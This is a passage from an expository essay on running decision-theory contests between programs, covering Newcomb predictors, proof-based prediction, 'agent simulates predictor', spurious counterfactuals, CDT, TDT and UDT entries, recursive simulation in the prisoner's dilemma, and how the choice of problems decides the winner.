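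If an entry cannot distinguish the simulated run from the real one, its choice could determine either what goes into the box or what is taken out. This uncertainty affects which choice is best even under CDT.

### Entries that do not stop

A simulation is useful only if it ends. An entry might contain an endless loop, by mistake or on purpose, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. The organiser therefore has to set a limit of N steps and decide what the predictor should forecast when an entry exceeds it.

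If an unfinished simulation counted as one-boxing, an entrant could write a program that wastes N steps and then takes both boxes. The predictor would stop the simulation and fill the box, and if the real run were allowed more time, the program would win $1,001,000. Counting an unfinished simulation as two-boxing closes this loophole, but it penalises slow programs that would take one box. A program that needs N + 1 steps to decide to take one box would win nothing, $1,000 less than a program that always takes both. Equal limits for the two runs would prevent this outcome, but the slow program would then never give an answer, and the organiser would need another rule for that case.

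Some entries are slow however well they are programmed. For example, an entry might search through all possible proofs, in order of length, until it finds one that establishes which choice pays more. Such a proof has to include the predictor's code, which contains the number N. For most large values of N, no description is much shorter than the number written in binary, which takes about log₂ N digits. There are about N different texts of that length, so a search that has to go through them all will take more than N steps. By then the predictor has stopped the simulation and left the box empty.

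The difficulty disappears if N is enormous but easy to describe, like 10 to the power of 10 billion. The proof can then be short, and the search can finish well within the limit. Such an entry must also track its running time, because its payoff depends on its speed as well as its choice. The value of N can determine whether an entry that reasons about the contest does any better than one that gets stuck.

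### Entries that run the predictor

If the rules include the predictor's code, an entry can try to forecast its own forecast. An entrant who wanted to embarrass the predictor could submit this:

```
contrary(rules):
    forecast = predictor(contrary, rules)
    if forecast is "one box":
        return "both boxes"
    else:
        return "one box"
```

If this program finishes, the forecast is wrong. But without a time limit, neither it nor the predictor finishes, because the predictor runs the program, which runs the predictor again, and so on without end.

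With a limit of N steps, the predictor stops before the entry has answered, forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty. If the real run has enough time to reproduce the predictor's whole run, the entry finds that the forecast was "both boxes", does the opposite by taking one box, and gets $0. The forecast was wrong, but the entry got the lowest possible score. A contest scored in dollars can therefore tolerate a few wrong forecasts, as long as entries gain nothing by causing them.

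An entry that can work out the forecast is much like a person who can see into the opaque box. Neal discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. If someone takes both boxes when she sees the million and one box when she does not, the predictor cannot be right about her. If she does the reverse, it is right whatever it predicts. So the accuracy of a forecast can depend on how the entry responds to it, and a better simulation would not change that.

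Endless mutual simulation also arises when two ordinary entries run each other. One remedy, which some cooperating programs in the prisoner's dilemma use, is to give each program a small chance ε of answering without simulating anything. The chance that the simulations go more than k levels deep is then (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows, so the process ends with probability 1.

### Prediction by proof

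A predictor can also work from an entry's text without running it. MIRROR, Howard's program from the previous section, does this crudely, by checking whether two texts match. A more capable predictor would use the entry's code and a set of mathematical axioms to search for a proof that the entry takes one box or a proof that it takes both.

Proving what a program will do can take far fewer steps than running it. An entry might carry out a trillion steps of irrelevant arithmetic before a last line that takes one box. A simulating predictor has to run every step, while a predictor that works by proof only has to establish that the arithmetic will end and that the last line does not depend on it. It can sometimes also prove that a program will loop forever, which running the program cannot show, or calculate the exact q of an entry that randomises. The entry also cannot detect that it is being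 simulated, because this predictor never runs it.

But the search may fail to find a proof. If an entry stops, writing out every step of its run proves what it does, but that proof may be longer than the predictor's limit. Some programs never stop, but this cannot be proved from the chosen axioms. The organiser again needs a default for when the search fails, usually an empty box. The forecast also depends on which axioms she chooses, a complication that simulation does not have.

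### "Agent simulates predictor"

The best-known problem with proof-based prediction, called "agent simulates predictor", arises when an entry has more computing power than its predictor. Gary Drescher described it in 2010. The entry can work out exactly what the predictor will do, so it treats the contents of the box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor cannot simulate the entry, but this reasoning is simple enough for it to follow, so it leaves the box empty.

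Vladimir Slepnev turned the story into a formal model, which *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through. The model uses two systems of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC. PA is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is stronger. It proves that everything PA proves about whole numbers is true, whereas PA cannot prove even its own consistency.

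The predictor searches all proofs in ZFC up to length N. If it finds a proof that the entry one-boxes, it fills the box. If it finds a proof that the entry two-boxes, or finds neither proof, it leaves the box empty.

The entry makes several passes through all proofs in PA, with no limit on length. It first looks for a proof that one of its two actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the action named in the first proof it finds. If it finds nothing, it takes both boxes.

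The result follows in five steps:

1. The predictor's search is finite. PA can therefore trace it from beginning to end and prove whether the box is full.
2. If the box is full, PA proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. The entry looks for this first, so it takes both boxes.
3. If the box is empty, PA proves that two-boxing leads to $1,000. It has no proof that either action leads to more. If there were one, the entry would act on it and would have to receive the larger sum, which an empty box cannot provide.
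4. The entry therefore takes both boxes in either case. This argument is short, and it relies on PA proving only true things, which ZFC can establish. As long as N is reasonably large, the predictor finds the argument.
5. The predictor leaves the box empty, and the entry takes both boxes and receives $1,000.

A one-line program that always takes one box would earn $1,000,000 from the same predictor, because ZFC proves that it takes one box. That is $999,000 more than the entry with unlimited powers of deduction earns.

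*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* also covers the case with the two methods exchanged. The predictor searches all proofs in PA, and the entry searches proofs in ZFC up to length N. The entry can't calculate the forecast directly because it can't trace an unlimited search, but it can prove that the forecast will be correct. The entry's own run is finite, so PA can trace it, and ZFC proves that PA will not prove anything false about it. It follows that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. The entry finds no proof of $1,001,000, since it would act on such a proof and the predictor would have correctly foreseen that action. It takes one box and gets the $1,000,000.

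The entry follows the same procedure in both versions, and the predictor is right in both, but the entry can prove different things about the predictor. If the entry can prove that the forecast is accurate, it connects the forecast with its own choice. It loses that connection if it can calculate the forecast.

A commenter on the post raised a possible defence of the losing entry. PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so as far as the entry can prove, the predictor might be using faulty axioms and two-boxing might be right. The commenter was still worried that the entry proves from PA that one-boxing would lead to $0, and does not prove that it would lead to $1,000,000. The statement about $0 is logically correct because the box is in fact empty, but it is a poor basis for the program's choice, because the predictor would have filled the box if the program one-boxed.

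Nobody could run the losing entry as described, because it would have to finish an infinite search for a nonexistent proof of $1,001,000 before looking for anything else. In the successful case both programs stop, because the entry's search has a limit and the predictor stops as soon as it finds a proof of the entry's choice. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, obtains the same two results by giving both sides oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no ordinary program can settle. It also mentions a finite version in which both sides search up to a limit and one limit is much higher than the other. This is the version that matters for a contest, because an organiser who gives the entries far more computing time than the predictor, perhaps out of generosity, could be creating these conditions.

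Some people disagree about whether this is a reasonable test of a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem on the grounds that the predictor responds only to the agent's decision, not to how the agent reaches it. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* begins with the observation that this defence does not seem to cover Drescher's problem, where the predictor's success depends on how complicated the entry's algorithm is. Two entries that make the same choice could receive different predictions because one is easier to analyse.

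One participant imagined a predictor that learns from earlier rounds in a long series. If an entry consistently takes one box, the predictor will eventually expect this, whatever the entry's source code looks like, so only the entry's policy matters. This argument is persuasive for a long series, but a predictor has no record to learn from when it forecasts a program it has never seen. Another participant asked why anyone would want to exclude the problem, since some decision theory might handle it without doing worse elsewhere. He thought the aim should be a theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems an agent is likely to face.

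### Simulating two entries together

So far the predictor has forecast one entry at a time. Kovarik and colleagues study two agents who watch a simulation of themselves playing a game together before they play it. These agents are themselves rational players, whereas in the previous section's program games the players are the people who submit the code.

A single joint simulation does not help agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent who has just watched the simulation can tell that she is in the real game, and her opponent has no later move that she could influence. Both agents therefore defect, whatever they have seen. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to playing the game twice when only the second round counts. In Newcomb's problem, the simulated entry has a reason to one-box because it receives the same input as the real entry, but here the inputs differ because only the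 real agents have a simulation to watch.

The remedy is to let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, as do the agents inside that one, and so on. To prevent an infinite chain, the device has a small chance, say 1%, of not starting each new simulation. When it doesn't start one, the two agents at that level have to move immediately. The agents one level up see those moves and then choose their own, and this repeats at each level until the real agents have seen the whole sequence. Only the real agents' moves determine the payoffs. With a 1% chance of stopping at each level, there are 99 simulations on average.

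An agent who has seen, for example, twelve earlier results cannot tell whether she is real or is herself being watched from above. The chance that she is real is only 1%. This makes cooperation possible. Suppose both agents cooperate as long as every result they have seen shows cooperation, and otherwise defect, a strategy known as grim trigger. With Howard's payoffs, an agent who follows it can expect 2 points. If she defects after a clean record, she gets 3 points in the 1% of cases where she is real. In the other 99%, the agents above her see the defection and defect as well, and the real game pays 1 point. Her average is

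0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02

so she does better to cooperate. With these payoffs, cooperation by grim trigger remains an equilibrium as long as the refusal rate is no higher than one half.

More generally, Kovarik and colleagues prove that when the refusal rate is constant, recursive joint simulation is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated version of the same game, in which each round counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. Results about repeated games therefore carry over directly, including the "folk theorems", which show, roughly, that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than she could secure alone. The equivalence also holds from the point of view of an agent inside the game who must estimate her place in the chain. If the refusal rate varies from level to level, the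 weights of the rounds vary correspondingly.

This lets programs in a one-shot contest use strategies from repeated play, which the organiser had abolished. Tit for Tat could cooperate when the device refuses to simulate and otherwise copy its opponent's move in the latest simulation. The drawbacks of repeated games also return. An agent can use grim trigger to extort its opponent. For example, it can demand that the opponent cooperate while it defects whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect permanently if the opponent refuses.

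An organiser with a limited computing budget would also have to cap the number of simulations. Kovarik and colleagues show that a limited budget corresponds to a finitely repeated game with an uncertain number of rounds, of which only the last counts. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent who has seen the maximum number of results knows that she is real, and defects. Agents one level below then have nothing to gain by cooperating, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the deepest simulation, as it does in a repeated game of known length. At a refusal rate of 1%, the chance of needing more than 2,000 simulations is about two in a billion, but even that chance rules out cooperation between perfectly rational agents who know about the cap.

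## Writing a decision theory as a program

A program that implements causal decision theory needs more than the theory's formula, which compares the expected results of different actions but doesn't supply those results. The program also needs a model of what depends on what in its situation, and a way to work out what would happen if it took an action that it won't take.

*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) treats a decision theory as one component of a larger agent. Other components infer a network of causes from observations, attach values to outcomes, and identify the part of the network that represents the agent. The decision theory receives the finished network and returns an action. The paper does not specify the other components, so in a tournament either the entrants would have to write them or the organiser would have to supply each problem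 as a finished network.

Another difficulty is that to reject an action such as two-boxing, a program has to assign it a payoff, even if the program's own code makes that action logically impossible. People rarely notice this difficulty because they do not know what they will choose until they have finished deliberating. A program that can prove things about its own code might prove what it will choose before it has finished comparing its options.

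### Naive decision theory

*Decision Theories*, the 2012 series about an imagined tournament, starts with the most obvious design, which its author calls naive decision theory:

```
naive(game, opponent):
    for each available action x:
        try to prove "if this program outputs x, the payoff is u"
    if this worked for every action:
        return the action with the largest u
    else:
        return a Nash equilibrium move
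```

The author tests it on a game with one player and no predictor. The program receives $1 if it outputs a and $10 if it outputs b. It should reason like this:

1. If this program outputs a, the payoff is $1.
2. If this program outputs b, the payoff is $10.
3. Therefore, output b.

But it could also reason like this:

1. This program outputs a.
2. If this program outputs a, the payoff is $1.
3. If this program outputs b, the payoff is $0.
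4. Therefore, output a.

Line 3 is true, even though the rules of the game award $10 for b. In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. The program outputs a, so "this program outputs b" is false, and line 3 is true whatever payoff it mentions. This is a spurious counterfactual, a formally valid but misleading statement that the program can prove only because it will not take the action described.

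The proof is consistent, even though line 1 looks circular because the program outputs a as a result of the proof and the proof relies on the program outputting a. If the program finds this proof first, it does output a, and every line is true. The better line of reasoning is just as consistent, so whether the program wins $10 or $1 depends on the order in which it searches for proofs.

The program can be wrong in this way only about actions it rejects. If it proved that b pays $1,000 and then output b, the game would have to pay it $1,000, which the game does not do. So the false figure for b must be low enough that the program chooses a.

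Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains how such a proof can exist even though nobody has assumed its conclusion. The theorem says that if a system of axioms can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. Vladimir Slepnev used this to show that a malicious "inference module", the part of the program that searches for proofs, can make the program choose badly without ever returning a false statement. The module searches through all possible proofs for one of "if this program outputs b, the payoff is $0" and returns it. If such a proof exists, the program acts on it and outputs a, which makes the statement vacuously true. A proof of the statement would therefore guarantee its truth, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists. The module finds it, and the program takes $1.

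Another participant, writing as gRR, proved that malicious code in the game can deceive a program even if its inference module is sound. The series warns that if an entrant published her code before the tournament, her rivals could write opponents that led her program to undervalue every move except the one they wanted.

One possible fix is to forbid the program to deduce its own output. This fails because the program could prove an innocent-looking statement about numbers that encodes the same fact, and no program can recognise every such encoding. Vladimir Nesov suggested a rule, which participants called "playing chicken", that the program must immediately take any action it proves it will not take. As long as its axioms are consistent, it can then never find such a proof, so the bad reasoning cannot begin. The entry in Slepnev's model of "agent simulates predictor" instead guards against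 this reasoning by looking for proofs of the largest payoffs first. In the $1 or $10 game, it would find that b leads to $10 before it considered any smaller sum.

### A program for causal decision theory

Later programs in the series avoid proving "if I do this, that will follow" about themselves. *Decision Theories* introduces substitution instead. To find the payoff for b, the program writes b into the game's code wherever the code calls for the program's output, and calculates the result. This gives $10 whatever the program eventually does, because the calculation does not use its actual choice.

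The CDT program uses this method in three steps:

1. It substitutes every pair of moves into the game's code and records the payoffs.
2. It tries to deduce its opponent's actual move from the opponent's code.
3. If it succeeds, it chooses the best reply to that move. Otherwise, it plays a Nash equilibrium.

The program holds the opponent's move fixed while comparing its own options, even though the opponent may have based that move on the program's code. Holding the move fixed corresponds to the do operator and is why the design counts as causal decision theory.

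Against Newcomb's predictor, the program calculates that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whichever move the predictor makes. It takes both boxes, a competent predictor deduces this, and the program gets $1,000. In the prisoner's dilemma, it defects against a copy of itself, and with Howard's payoffs each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating. But the program is hard to exploit. An opponent can push it below its worst Nash equilibrium payoff only by giving up any gain of its own over that equilibrium.

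An entrant could add a rule to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma whenever the opponent's code is identical, as Howard's MIRROR does, and another to take only one box when facing a predictor. The series treats such rules as patches. They don't cover games with three players, for example. A program that cooperates only with its own copies also misses the chance to cooperate with programs that improve on CDT in other ways.

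### A program for timeless decision theory

The TDT program substitutes simpler programs into the opponent's input, computes how the opponent would respond to each, and imitates the most successful one. It can do this without working out what would follow from a false statement about its own output.

In the simplest version, the stand-ins are programs that always make the same move. A program that always one-boxes would earn $1,000,000, because Newcomb's predictor would fill the box, and one that always two-boxes would earn $1,000, because the predictor would leave it empty. The TDT program therefore takes one box.

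This version can fail against a weak predictor, which might be able to analyse a one-line program but not the longer TDT program. The predictor would then leave the box empty, and the TDT program would take one box and get nothing. A revised version fixes this by checking how the predictor will respond to the program's code. If it cannot confirm that it will do at least as well as the program it is imitating, it falls back on a Nash equilibrium and collects $1,000.

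The other fault is that two copies still defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Each copy calculates that the other would defect against a program that always cooperates, because defecting scores more, and would also defect against one that always defects. With Howard's payoffs, always cooperating would therefore score 0 points and always defecting would score 1, so each copy defects.

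The full version also evaluates stand-ins that predict the opponent's move and respond to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the four possible rules are to always cooperate, always defect, match the opponent's move, or do the opposite. A program that follows the matching rule rewards predicted cooperation the way Newcomb's predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, so a TDT program cooperates with it. The matching rule therefore earns 2 points against a copy, and no other rule earns more.

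Before imitating the stand-in, each copy has to confirm that the other will cooperate with the copy itself as well as with the stand-in. If there were a proof that one copy's check succeeds, that copy would cooperate. The other copy's check would then succeed, and it would cooperate too, which is what the first check required. A proof of success would therefore guarantee success, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof, and both copies cooperate. The same logic could lead the naive program to a bad choice.

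The author later found a flaw in this argument and repaired it. Some pairs of stand-ins have no stable result, such as one designed to match its opponent and one designed to do the opposite, so the repaired version has to exclude such cases. The check also needs a time limit, because an unlimited search for a proof might never end.

### A program for updateless decision theory

*Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post in which Wei Dai proposed UDT, describes an algorithm that has its own source code and a string of data representing all its memories and observations, and must choose an output string. A UDT-like entry would calculate each policy's average payoff over all the situations it might face, again by substitution, and then return the best policy's output for its actual input.

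Like the TDT program, this entry would one-box against a predictor that can analyse it and cooperate with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. The two programs differ when an input reveals that the best policy will lead to a loss this time. A commenter on the series proposed a game in which one player can receive 2 points only if the other accepts a loss of 1. If either refuses, both get nothing. The author replied that CDT and TDT programs would refuse the loss, but that UDT would sometimes accept it when playing against itself.

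Suppose the organiser flips a coin to assign the two roles to an entry and its copy. A policy of accepting the loss gives the entry 2 points half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 0.5, while a policy of refusing gives it 0. The UDT entry accepts the loss even after reading that it has the losing role. Refusing at that point would score higher, but a policy of refusing would also forfeit the 2 points in the other role.

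The table summarises the results against a predictor that can analyse the entry, and in the prisoner's dilemma with Howard's payoffs.

| Entry | Newcomb's predictor | A copy |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | May two-box because of a spurious counterfactual | May defect for the same reason |
| CDT | Two-boxes, $1,000 | Defects, 1 point each |
| CDT with a rule for copies | Two-boxes, $1,000 | Cooperates, 2 points each |
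| Simple TDT | One-boxes, $1,000,000 | Defects, 1 point each |
| Full TDT | One-boxes, $1,000,000 | Cooperates, 2 points each |
| UDT-like | One-boxes, $1,000,000 | Cooperates, 2 points each |

The simple and full TDT programs are meant to express the same theory, but they score differently when each plays a copy of itself. An organiser who received only the simple version might conclude that TDT cannot cooperate with itself.

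### The model supplied to the entry

All these programs receive a description that already separates the entry, its opponent and the game. A critic of the 2012 series thought this was misguided because the world does not divide neatly into such parts. In the critic's view, supporters of a decision theory should at least acknowledge the problem of recognising yourself and other agents in the world.

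The same issue arises if the organiser describes each problem as a network, with arrows from causes to effects. Altair presents EDT, CDT and TDT as algorithms that calculate expected utility in the same way but edit the network differently. EDT leaves it unchanged. CDT removes the arrows leading into the agent's action. TDT adds a "logical node" that stands for the result of the agent's computation, with arrows to every place where that computation occurs, and treats this node as the decision.

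A missing logical node can cause errors even when nobody is making a decision. Altair imagines Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers who build separate machines to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. Before anyone sees the results, the third digit is equally likely to be odd or even. If you learn that the Chinese machine's third digit is odd, the chance that a correctly working Mayan machine's third digit is even falls to zero. But in a network with no connection between the machines, that chance stays at one half. The network needs a node for the product itself. Adding a shared physical cause is not enough, because once you know how both machines are built, learning about the cause gives you no further information about their outputs.

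In Newcomb's problem, the same omission can change an entry's choice:

| Network | What the entry varies | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| No connection between action and forecast | Its action | Two boxes |
| The entry's procedure determines both | Its action alone | Two boxes |
| The entry's procedure determines both | The output of its procedure | One box |

With the unconnected network, even an EDT entry two-boxes, because one-boxing is not evidence in that network that the box is full. An entry that expects the organiser to supply the logical node would fail for the same reason. If the network does include a logical node for the decision procedure, an entrant could apply the causal formula to it, take one box, and still call the program a version of CDT, since Altair says that adding logical nodes can be considered an addendum to CDT.

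The probabilities in the network can be just as decisive. Suppose a TDT entry in the prisoner's dilemma assigns probability c to its opponent's using the same procedure. If the opponent uses some other procedure, it cooperates with a fixed probability k, whatever the entry does. With Howard's payoffs, the entry's expected scores are

Cooperate: 2c + 2(1 − c)k

Defect: 1 + 2(1 − c)k

Cooperating is better when c exceeds one half. Two entries can therefore follow the same theory and face the same opponent but act differently, because one that estimates c at 45% defects and one that estimates it at 55% cooperates.

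EDT also depends on its input. Altair analyses a relative of the smoking lesion problem in which a parasite causes illness and may also make people fond of cats. If enjoying cats is worth s and illness costs B, an EDT agent lets herself enjoy cats only when

s / B > P(ill | enjoys cats) − P(ill | does not)

With the stakes of the smoking lesion, the left-hand side is 0.001, so even a slight correlation makes an EDT agent abstain. But if the lesion works by causing a craving, the agent may already feel the craving before she chooses. Once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so the right-hand side falls to zero and she smokes. Neal discusses this reply, known as the "tickle defence". An organiser therefore affects the EDT entry's choice by deciding whether to include the craving in its input.

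An entry could instead try to infer the network from data. Yudkowsky and Soares call the connection that FDT needs "subjunctive dependence", and use an example to distinguish it from correlation. Two calculators, in Paris and Tokyo, give the same answer to a sum and also happen to be pink. If the owner of the Paris calculator had bought a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still have been pink. A program that only had a record of matching answers and colours could not determine which matches reflected a real dependence.

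Topper notes that FDT lacks a method for detecting such dependence from raw data. Altair similarly says that no algorithm yet exists for deciding where logical nodes belong and what probabilities to attach to them.

An FDT entry might lose because the theory recommended a bad action, or because the organiser or entrant supplied the wrong network. Readers cannot tell which from the score alone. If the organiser published each entry's network with its score, readers could at least check whether the theory recommends the losing action given that network.

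### An entry that may be the simulation

A simulating predictor poses a problem for CDT in particular. The CDT program described above two-boxes because its action cannot affect the forecast. But if the program might be running inside the predictor, its action might produce the forecast.

Neal works this out for a person who knows that the predictor simulates her thoughts. She gives equal probability to being the real participant and being the simulation. If she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000, whatever the simulation did. If she is the simulation, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the box, and the real participant receives it whether he takes one box or two. CDT therefore puts the average advantage of one-boxing at

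½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500

This does not depend on the predictor's accuracy or on equal probabilities. With these sums, one-boxing is better whenever the chance of being the simulation is greater than 1 in 1,001. EDT recommends one-boxing too, but puts the advantage at $999,000 for a perfect predictor, because it also counts the choice as evidence about what the other version does.

The argument requires the simulated participant to care what happens to the real one. A simulation that cared only about itself would gain nothing from filling the box, because it would stop existing soon after its decision. The participant would then reason as if she were real, and under CDT she would take both boxes. Neal considers such indifference bizarre, since the two have almost the same thoughts and neither can be sure which she is. Slight concern is enough. If she is equally likely to be real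 or simulated, one-boxing is better when the simulation values the real participant's money at more than a thousandth of its own.

The entrant settles this question for a program when she defines what it maximises. If the program counts only money paid out in the current run, one-boxing never earns more than two-boxing, because a simulated run pays nothing. If it counts all the money credited to it in the contest, one-boxing has the advantage that Neal calculates.

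The same choice affects how a CDT program treats a copy. Under the 2012 rules, a program cannot tell whether it is the original, and the entrant receives only the original's winnings. Suppose a CDT program in the prisoner's dilemma with Howard's payoffs assigns a 50% chance to being the original and counts only the original's points. Cooperating lowers the original's score by 1 point if the program is the original and raises it by 2 points if the program is the copy. The average gain is half a point, so the program cooperates. The program in *Decision Theories* defects because it counts the payoff of whichever player it is.

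Neal also assumes that a detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. If the simulation were a "zombie" with no experience, the participant would know that she was not the simulation, and Neal thinks she should then take both boxes. Someone might object that a participant who could be a simulation is not facing Newcomb's problem, because the boxes may not yet be filled. Neal replies that if this is right, near-perfect prediction is impossible in a genuine Newcomb problem.

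Neal does not claim that his conclusion applies to artificial intelligences on digital computers. He says it is unclear whether two identical runs would produce two conscious beings or one. An entrant could avoid the question by writing a probability of one half into the code, but another entrant could write in zero and also call her program CDT.

### Less accurate predictors

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether a CDT agent who is uncertain which run she is in can choose the policy she would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

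They consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time, which might work by flipping a coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and uses the result. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box. The agent therefore runs once on heads, for real, and twice on tails, once in simulation and once for real. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should divide her belief among these three runs. "Halfers" give heads 50% and split the other 50% equally between the two tails runs, so the agent has a 25% chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" give all three runs equal weight, so the chance is one third. In both cases, CDT recommends one-boxing, with an expected gain over two-boxing of $249,250 for halfers and about $332,667 for thirders.

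The two methods disagree only when the predictor is barely better than chance. If it runs a simulation with probability t and otherwise guesses, its accuracy is (1 + t)/2. A thirder assigns probability t/(1 + t) to being the simulation, so she one-boxes when t is greater than 0.001, which means an accuracy above 0.5005. This is also the accuracy above which one-boxers earn more on average than two-boxers. A halfer assigns probability t/2 and one-boxes only when the accuracy is above about 0.501. Between these two accuracies, a CDT entry that uses the halfer's rule two-boxes and earns less on average than a one-boxer.

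Cooper and colleagues also model more complicated kinds of dependence as simulations. Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, Theodora, who has to decide twice without remembering the first occasion. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability

1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority five times out of six, and otherwise did the opposite. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns a probability of 1/7 to being real. Other patterns may not match any finite number of simulations, but models with more and more simulations can approximate any continuous pattern.

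Under their assumptions, the best policy is always among those that CDT can recommend when it gives every run equal weight. But CDT may recommend other policies too. For instance, Neal considers a predictor that follows the majority of three simulations. If each of the other runs takes one box with probability p, CDT puts the advantage of one-boxing at

−¼ × 1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

The factor 2p(1 − p) is the chance that the other two simulations disagree, which is the only case where a simulated run can change the forecast. Neal uses this formula to derive the best policy, which is to one-box almost always. But if p is zero, the formula gives −$250, so an entry that expects its other runs to two-box will also two-box, confirm its expectation, and earn $1,000. If the entry starts with any p between about 1 in 6,000 and the best policy, it does better, by the formula, to raise p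 towards that policy. A CDT entry's score can therefore depend on the initial guess at p that its author coded.

The general result also requires the forecast to change continuously with the agent's policy. In some discontinuous cases, no reasonable way of dividing belief among the runs always makes CDT compatible with the best policy. The result does not cover a predictor that fills the box whenever an entry's probability of one-boxing exceeds one half, because its forecast is discontinuous at one half. The result also assumes that the runs randomise independently, which they do not if the organiser gives them the same seed. Finally, it assumes that the agent can randomise, because the version of CDT that Cooper and colleagues use works badly without randomisation, even in much simpler problems.

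A predictor that works by proof never runs the entry, so a CDT entry has no simulated run to consider and can return to two-boxing. Cooper and colleagues mention the possible reply that if an agent should identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does, perhaps she should also identify with the prediction, even if the predictor did not simulate her. A CDT programmer who accepted this would write an entry that one-boxes against both kinds of predictor.

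Under this version of CDT, an agent who may be simulated thinks she controls either the forecast or the real choice, depending on which run she is in, while an FDT agent treats her decision as settling both. But with a perfect simulating predictor, this version of CDT, FDT and EDT would all score $1,000,000. Neal acknowledges that this version of the problem does not help to decide between CDT and EDT. A CDT entry that counts only the money from its current run would finish with $1,000, so scores could differ more between two versions of CDT than between CDT and its rivals.

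## How the choice of problems decides the winner

An entrant can program a decision theory correctly and still lose because of the problems the organiser chose. *How can we compare decision theories?*, a LessWrong post, asks whether any theory could do at least as well as its rivals on every problem. It starts with the easier question of whether any strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma gets the best possible result against every opponent.

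No strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma does best against every opponent, because any opening move is a mistake against some opponent. Opening with cooperation loses a point against a program that always defects. Opening with defection is a mistake against grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the match. With Axelrod's points and a match of 200 moves, a player who opens with defection against grim trigger can score at most 204 points, whereas cooperating throughout would earn 600.

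The post then constructs problems that single out a decision theory in the same way. In one, the predictor lets an agent take one of two envelopes. The right envelope always holds $1,000. The left holds $1 billion if the agent is not using theory A to decide, and nothing if she is. An agent using A can therefore get at most $1,000, while any other agent can get $1 billion.

The post also gives a construction in which the predictor looks only at choices, since some readers might object to one that pays people according to their theory. If A and B are really different theories, they must recommend different actions in some problem. The predictor simulates the agent in that problem and then offers her two envelopes. The right one again holds $1,000. The left one holds $1,000,000 if the simulated agent did what B recommends, and is otherwise empty. Followers of B therefore get $1,000,000, while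 followers of A get $1,000. Exchanging A and B in the construction reverses the result, so each theory beats the other in some problem.

*Splitting Decision Theories* also starts from the fact that two distinct theories must disagree about some problems, and its author wondered whether theories could be ranked by how well agents do on those problems. This is difficult because, for any problem where B's advice earns less than A's, an organiser can add a pair of envelopes that pays people for having followed B.

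### Objections to the envelopes

Several participants denied that the simulated choice counts against theory A. One pointed out that the simulated agent has never heard of the envelopes. If she knew what the predictor would do with her answer, she would take that into account, so her loss comes from ignorance and not from a bad theory. This explains the loss well, but the loss still counts in the score. An organiser who accepts the explanation has to tell every entry which problems are on the list and how they are connected.

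Another participant thought the example exposed a weakness in UDT. He compared it to a predictor who asks whether you prefer red or blue and pays you $1,000,000 if you name its favourite colour. Your answer should depend on how common you think red-loving predictors are, just as a UDT agent's choice in the original problem should depend on how likely she thinks it is that envelopes will follow. He wanted a theory that needs only a description of the problem it faces, and he accepted that such a theory would presumably win the original problem and lose the envelope problem.

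A third objection was that agents following theories such as TDT can recognise a connection between an action and a later loss, so only an arbitrary restriction could make them choose the losing action. That is true if they know about the connection, but the simulated agent doesn't. One reply gave an extreme example in which the predictor fills the envelope only if the agent, while dealing with the earlier problem, recited the 1st, 4th and 9th prime numbers and so on up to the 100th. Every sensible theory fails this test, but it wouldn't change the ranking in a contest because all the entries would lose the same amount. The original envelopes do change the ranking because only one theory's followers get the million.

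### A contest of two problems

Suppose an organiser gives weight w to Newcomb's problem and weight 1 − w to a companion problem. In the companion, she simulates the entry in Newcomb's problem and pays it $1,000,000 if it took both boxes there and $1,000 if it took one. With a perfect predictor, the scores are

One-boxer: w × 1,000,000 + (1 − w) × 1,000

Two-boxer: w × 1,000 + (1 − w) × 1,000,000

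The one-boxer's lead is (2w − 1) × $999,000. If w is 0.6, the one-boxer wins by $600,400 to $400,600, and if w is 0.4, it loses by the same scores. The two programs tie at $500,500 each if w is 0.5.

Wolfgang Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a very similar companion problem, Newcomb's Revenge. A demon fills the opaque box for people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem and leaves it empty for people who would one-box. Everybody takes both boxes, since the choice affects only the extra $1,000. Committed two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and committed one-boxers with $1,000. With Newcomb's Revenge as the companion, the tie moves slightly, to w = 0.50025.

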